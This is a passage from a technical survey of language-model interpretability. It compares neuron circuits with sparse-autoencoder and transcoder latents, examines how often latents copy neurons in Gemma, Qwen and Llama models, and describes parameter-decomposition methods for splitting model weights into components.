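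Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. Earlier comparisons had used those output coordinates as the baseline for SAEs, which made the network's own units look much worse than they are.

SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits until Arora and colleagues changed how they scored the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in steps from its level on one sentence to its level on the other and averages the gradient along the way. It is noisy in deep networks, and it took ten backward passes in this case. They replaced it with RelP, which takes one backward pass and holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each nonlinearity fixed, so that the rest of the calculation is linear.

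RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, as in Llama's gated neurons. For the product 2 × 3, multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 both times, a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each number a credit of 3, so the credits add up to the product, 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results in both tests. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream, so the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed.

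However, the task is simple, and a circuit of MLP neurons doesn't explain how attention carries the subject's number to the verb. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the instruction-tuned version of the model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found the same groups among the latents of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer.

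Changing the value of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the answer. The six groups are weaker evidence of a complete explanation, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out most of the 257 neurons. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

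### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoder latents give similar circuits, they may often be the same units. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons.

A gated neuron has two input directions, so they first had to find a single direction to compare with a latent's encoder. For an input x, the neuron's two readings, g and u, and its value, a, are:

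g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = σ(g) u

The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so a strongly active neuron has a value of about g times u. If g and u are both 3, the value is 9, and if g is 3 and u is −3, it is −9. When g and u are similar in size, the input direction that changes the value most is w_up + w_gate if u is positive and w_up − w_gate if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative ones.

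A latent counts as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such matches can't arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction's best match among a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would have a similarity of about 0.08.

The table shows results for one Gemma Scope transcoder per model, two thirds of the way through the network, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column gives the share of all latent activations that come from neuron-aligned latents.

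| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two shares differ because neuron-aligned latents are active more than ten times as often as other latents. The neuron-aligned share of the dictionary rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons per layer, while all four dictionaries have 262,144 latents.

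The figures are lower at a stricter threshold of 0.7. Averaged over the second half of each model, neuron-aligned latents then account for 14% to 59% of activations across the 13 transcoders, and for more than half in seven. They make up less than a fifth of the dictionary in all but two transcoders. In attribution graphs, they account for about 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

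These latents copy their neurons imperfectly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical latent is active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. The encoder and decoder both have to match the neuron, because when only the decoder matched well, the neuron's value was often a poor guide to whether the latent was active.

SAEs can copy neurons too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an SAE on the output of the same MLP, and 4.4% of its latents matched a neuron's output direction at a looser threshold of 0.5. Those latents produced 19% of the activations.

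### Neurons behind line-position latents

The latents that track line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku have counterparts in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters and looked for latents most active at a particular distance from the start of the line. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest latents each followed the activity of a single neuron, and six of those seven also matched their neuron in their weights.

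The latents in Haiku divide a smooth curve into overlapping stretches. Such a division could come entirely from training the dictionary to produce sparse codes. In Gemma, however, some neurons also respond to limited stretches of the line, so the division is partly present in the network itself.

Latents that respond to a particular position align with neurons much less often outside the clearest cases. Across all layers, 142 latents passed a loose test for responding to position, and only 27 of them were neuron-aligned.

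### Whether the other latents match anything

Most latents don't match any single neuron. They could still describe real steps in the network's computation, for example by combining what several neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt this for three reasons.

Their first argument uses the Jacobian to test trained transcoders, whereas Olah proposed using it as a training loss. Each active latent contributes one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, the product of its decoder and encoder directions. They add up these matrices for a group of latents and take the sum's cosine similarity with the MLP's Jacobian, which shows how much of the MLP's local behaviour the group reproduces. For the memorising transcoder in Olah's toy problem, this similarity is 0.58 at the repeated point.

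For a Gemma Scope transcoder in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Latents included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron-aligned only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

A similarity of 0.3 is low partly because 47 active latents can reproduce only 47 of the 2,560 directions in which the input can change. If the MLP responded equally to all 2,560, the best possible score would be 0.14. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the low similarity, though, because in late layers an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

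The test somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per neuron, and a latent that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. But a latent that represented the joint effect of several neurons should also score well, so the low score for the other latents is still informative.

The Jacobian describes only small changes. A ReLU neuron with an input of 1 has a slope of 1. At that slope, lowering the input by 3 would lower the output by 3, but the output actually falls by only 1, to 0. Interventions often make changes this large, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoders respond to them as the MLP does.

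Their second argument is that the other latents rarely reappear when training starts from a different random seed, much as others had found for SAEs. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents whose encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a latent from the other run.

| Dictionary size | Shared between seeds | Neuron-aligned | Both |
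|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many latents as the smallest but only 2.2 times as many shared ones. In the smallest, 78% of the shared latents are neuron-aligned, compared with 48% in the largest. Larger dictionaries therefore find more stable latents that match no neuron, but they add far more unstable ones.

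The third argument is that latents not aligned with neurons barely learn. In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 latents, the encoders of neuron-aligned latents ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the encoders of the other latents kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions.

The second and third arguments are not fully independent, because latents that stay close to their starting directions can't match between runs whose seeds give different starting directions. Both results could mean only that these transcoders needed longer or better training.

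Results from JumpReLU transcoders support this doubt. At the same dictionary size and in the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found about 67,000 latents shared between seeds but only 13,000 neuron-aligned latents, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Most active latents had also moved well away from their starting directions. The claim that mainly neuron-aligned latents are stable therefore holds for their TopK transcoders but not for their JumpReLU ones.

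The stability of those 54,000 latents does not make them faithful. The Gemma Scope transcoder in the Jacobian test also uses a JumpReLU, and its latents that matched no neuron reproduced very little of the MLP's local behaviour. Nobody has yet established what the stable latents represent.

### How much the starting point decides

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders whose encoders started along neuron directions instead of random ones. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, this raised the share with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. FVU changed little, from 0.195 to 0.209. Very different sets of latents can therefore have similar reconstruction error, and the starting point strongly affects which set training finds.

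They found something similar when they trained ordinary gated MLPs to copy the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons explained 97.7% of the variance, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. A copy with an eighth as many neurons still explained about 85% of the variance, although it matched fewer than 1% of the original neurons. In the smaller copies, several neurons could jointly replace one original neuron without any of them resembling it. So even a copy built from the same kind of unit as the original layer can reproduce most of that layer's output without learning its individual neurons.

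### Reconstruction that the network doesn't need

Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoders raises a further doubt about what latents capture. Across several models, the most active neurons, with a trained linear map to correct their output, had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU. Without the correction, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B did worse on FVU than always guessing the mean.

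The comparison with transcoders isn't quite fair, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to lower KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained without that objective. Their comparison between corrections avoids this problem, because they trained every version on both measures. Adding a skip connection and a further correction for each neuron lowered FVU but did not improve KL divergence. Some of the structure that improves reconstruction therefore seems to make no difference to what the model predicts.

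In circuit tracing, a dictionary may therefore contain latents that are there only because they explain variance the model never uses. But not every latent without a matching neuron is necessarily of this kind. A latent for a rare phrase might barely affect the average KL divergence but still matter whenever the phrase occurs.

### What single neurons miss

Transcoders do best on rare phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they looked in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the transcoder latent and the neuron that best distinguished the pair from texts containing only one of its words. The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the chosen neuron.

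A probe that combined eight neurons could still detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons contain the information even though no single neuron is dedicated to a pair. As with other probes, this accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The advantage also depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for a plain TopK one and 0.6% for neurons. On the 113 classification tasks where SAE latents had shown no advantage over the original activations, the best single neuron did slightly better than the best transcoder latent in all eight models tested.

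Neurons also become harder to interpret below their highest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked it which unit another text belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but their scores fell noticeably when the texts came from the whole range.

One case shows how a transcoder can help. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent" and "visible", another responds to colours in general, and another responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One latent in a TopK transcoder responds only to "red", and its decoder is close to a mixture of four neurons:

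0.49 × "red or transparent" + 0.40 × "colour" + 0.21 × "red or ted" + 0.18 × "rid or rig"

The mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the decoder, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. Each neuron is ambiguous, but their combination has one meaning. This latent probably describes something the MLP computes, even though it isn't neuron-aligned. The Gemma Scope transcoder separated the meanings less well on this prompt, and one of its latents still mixed "red" with "transparent".

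Neurons are also a less convincing substitute in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron-aligned latents account for almost none of the activations in the first layers, and for more than half only from the middle of the model onwards. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, in which case a dictionary would add more there.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have many more neurons per layer than dense models, and these neurons may be more specialised. In Gemma 4 26B, neurons from the routed experts passed the word-pair test for 20.1% of pairs. One MoE layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 latents could represent almost every neuron twice, once for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder of this size, and it matched only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on MoE models, but they trained transcoders on only one layer.

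Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is also preliminary. In two of these transcoders, the less a latent's encoder resembled a neuron, the more of its output went to later layers, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93. They think this suggests that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. But useful shortcuts would also write mainly to later layers, so this evidence is as ambiguous as the earlier signs of skipping.

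### Splitting the weights

A "red" feature shared by several neurons is hard to study one neuron at a time. A transcoder can isolate the feature, but it may replace the network's calculation with a different one. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid both problems by dividing the network's own weights into parts. Its central assumption is that the network uses only a few of these parts on any given input.

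*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be in use on each input, and each should be as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues keep these requirements and add a stricter test of whether the unused parts really are unused. They write each weight matrix as

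W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, so if v_c · x is 2, the component contributes 2u_c. It resembles a latent with an encoder and a decoder, but it has no threshold of its own, and the network's original nonlinearities stay in place. Δ is what the components leave out, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates how important each component is on each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same when each component is multiplied by any number m_c between g_c and 1. A component with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, plus a penalty on the importance values. It chooses some multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination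 that changes the output most.

Testing many combinations prevents a kind of splitting that transcoders allow. Suppose a layer doubles a number, and a decomposition has one component that doubles small numbers and another that doubles large ones. For an input of 1, the first component alone correctly gives 2. But the second component has no threshold to keep it off, so switching it on as well gives 4, and the decomposition fails the test. A transcoder could use the same two units without penalty, because each would stay at zero on the other's inputs.

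The stricter test also detects units that cancel each other out. If one unit adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Arora and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit at once, so their 200-neuron circuits could omit such a pair and still pass their test. Bushnaq and colleagues found that searching for damaging combinations was important for identifying the nodes of their circuits, and they think this casts some doubt on circuits found in other ways.

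### What weight components recover

Parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when those mechanisms act on features in superposition, need more than one dimension, or don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. Researchers have also used it to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained for that task.

Components can still be polysemantic. If two mechanisms write in the same direction u but read along different directions, their sum is

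u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

One component can therefore implement both mechanisms. If the two never operate on the same input, merging them doesn't increase the number of components in use. Bushnaq and colleagues penalize components that are important on many tokens to discourage this, but in some decompositions they still saw components that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

The largest language model they decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different conditions. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

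| Components | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components on, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The important components therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour, but the last row shows a large loss for a description meant to contain everything the model uses. The decomposition also fails under a search for damaging combinations of the "unimportant" components. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but these components can still change the output drastically.

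They also compared the components with transcoders for the same model. With each method's usual training objective, the components gave a lower loss at the same sparsity. When the researchers trained and evaluated both methods on matching objectives, the components no longer had a clear advantage, although they were more robust to a change of objective. The components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

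The evidence against splitting is stronger. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Parameter decomposition also applies directly to attention, where researchers have struggled to explain with sparse dictionaries why a head attends to a token. A head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components, much like the pairs of latents in Kamath and colleagues' method, but taken from the weights. In the model's second layer, one such pair spans several heads and makes them attend to recent tokens. Removing its query component sharply reduced this attention in those heads, while removing other query components had little effect.

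Both components in this pair are important on more than 96% of tokens. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in a layer if all were used on every token, because it relies on different parts being needed at different times.

### Larger models, one matrix at a time

By late 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only to selected matrices. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai decompose an attention output matrix in Qwen3-8B into 36,864 components. They also decompose single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

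To make this practical, they train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream together with the components. Each latent switches one component on or off:

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here g_c is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ directly with the matrix's output, without running the rest of the model. A transcoder is a special case in which the direction that switches a component on is also the direction it reads. Separating the two lets one direction switch a component on while the component reads a different one.

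Cao and colleagues compared their components with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method on the Gemma matrix. For each component, a language model had to pick out the one text in five that did not belong. It succeeded 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' components and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues'. The test covered only one matrix and was run by the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that the results from the four-layer model do not easily extend to larger models.

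In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues also recovered parts of the circuit that completes "Mary and John" sentences, without using labels from it. One component in an early head detects the repeated name and feeds a later component that helps stop the final heads from choosing that name. Comparing the recovered components with the circuit's known steps provides a check that readability scores can't.

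Cao and colleagues' method scales better, but it does not require unused components to be independently removable. They tried adding that requirement and found mixed or negative effects. Their components also take their on-off pattern from latents trained to reconstruct activations sparsely. If those latents merge colour with shape, or divide a circle in the wrong places, the components can have the same flaw.
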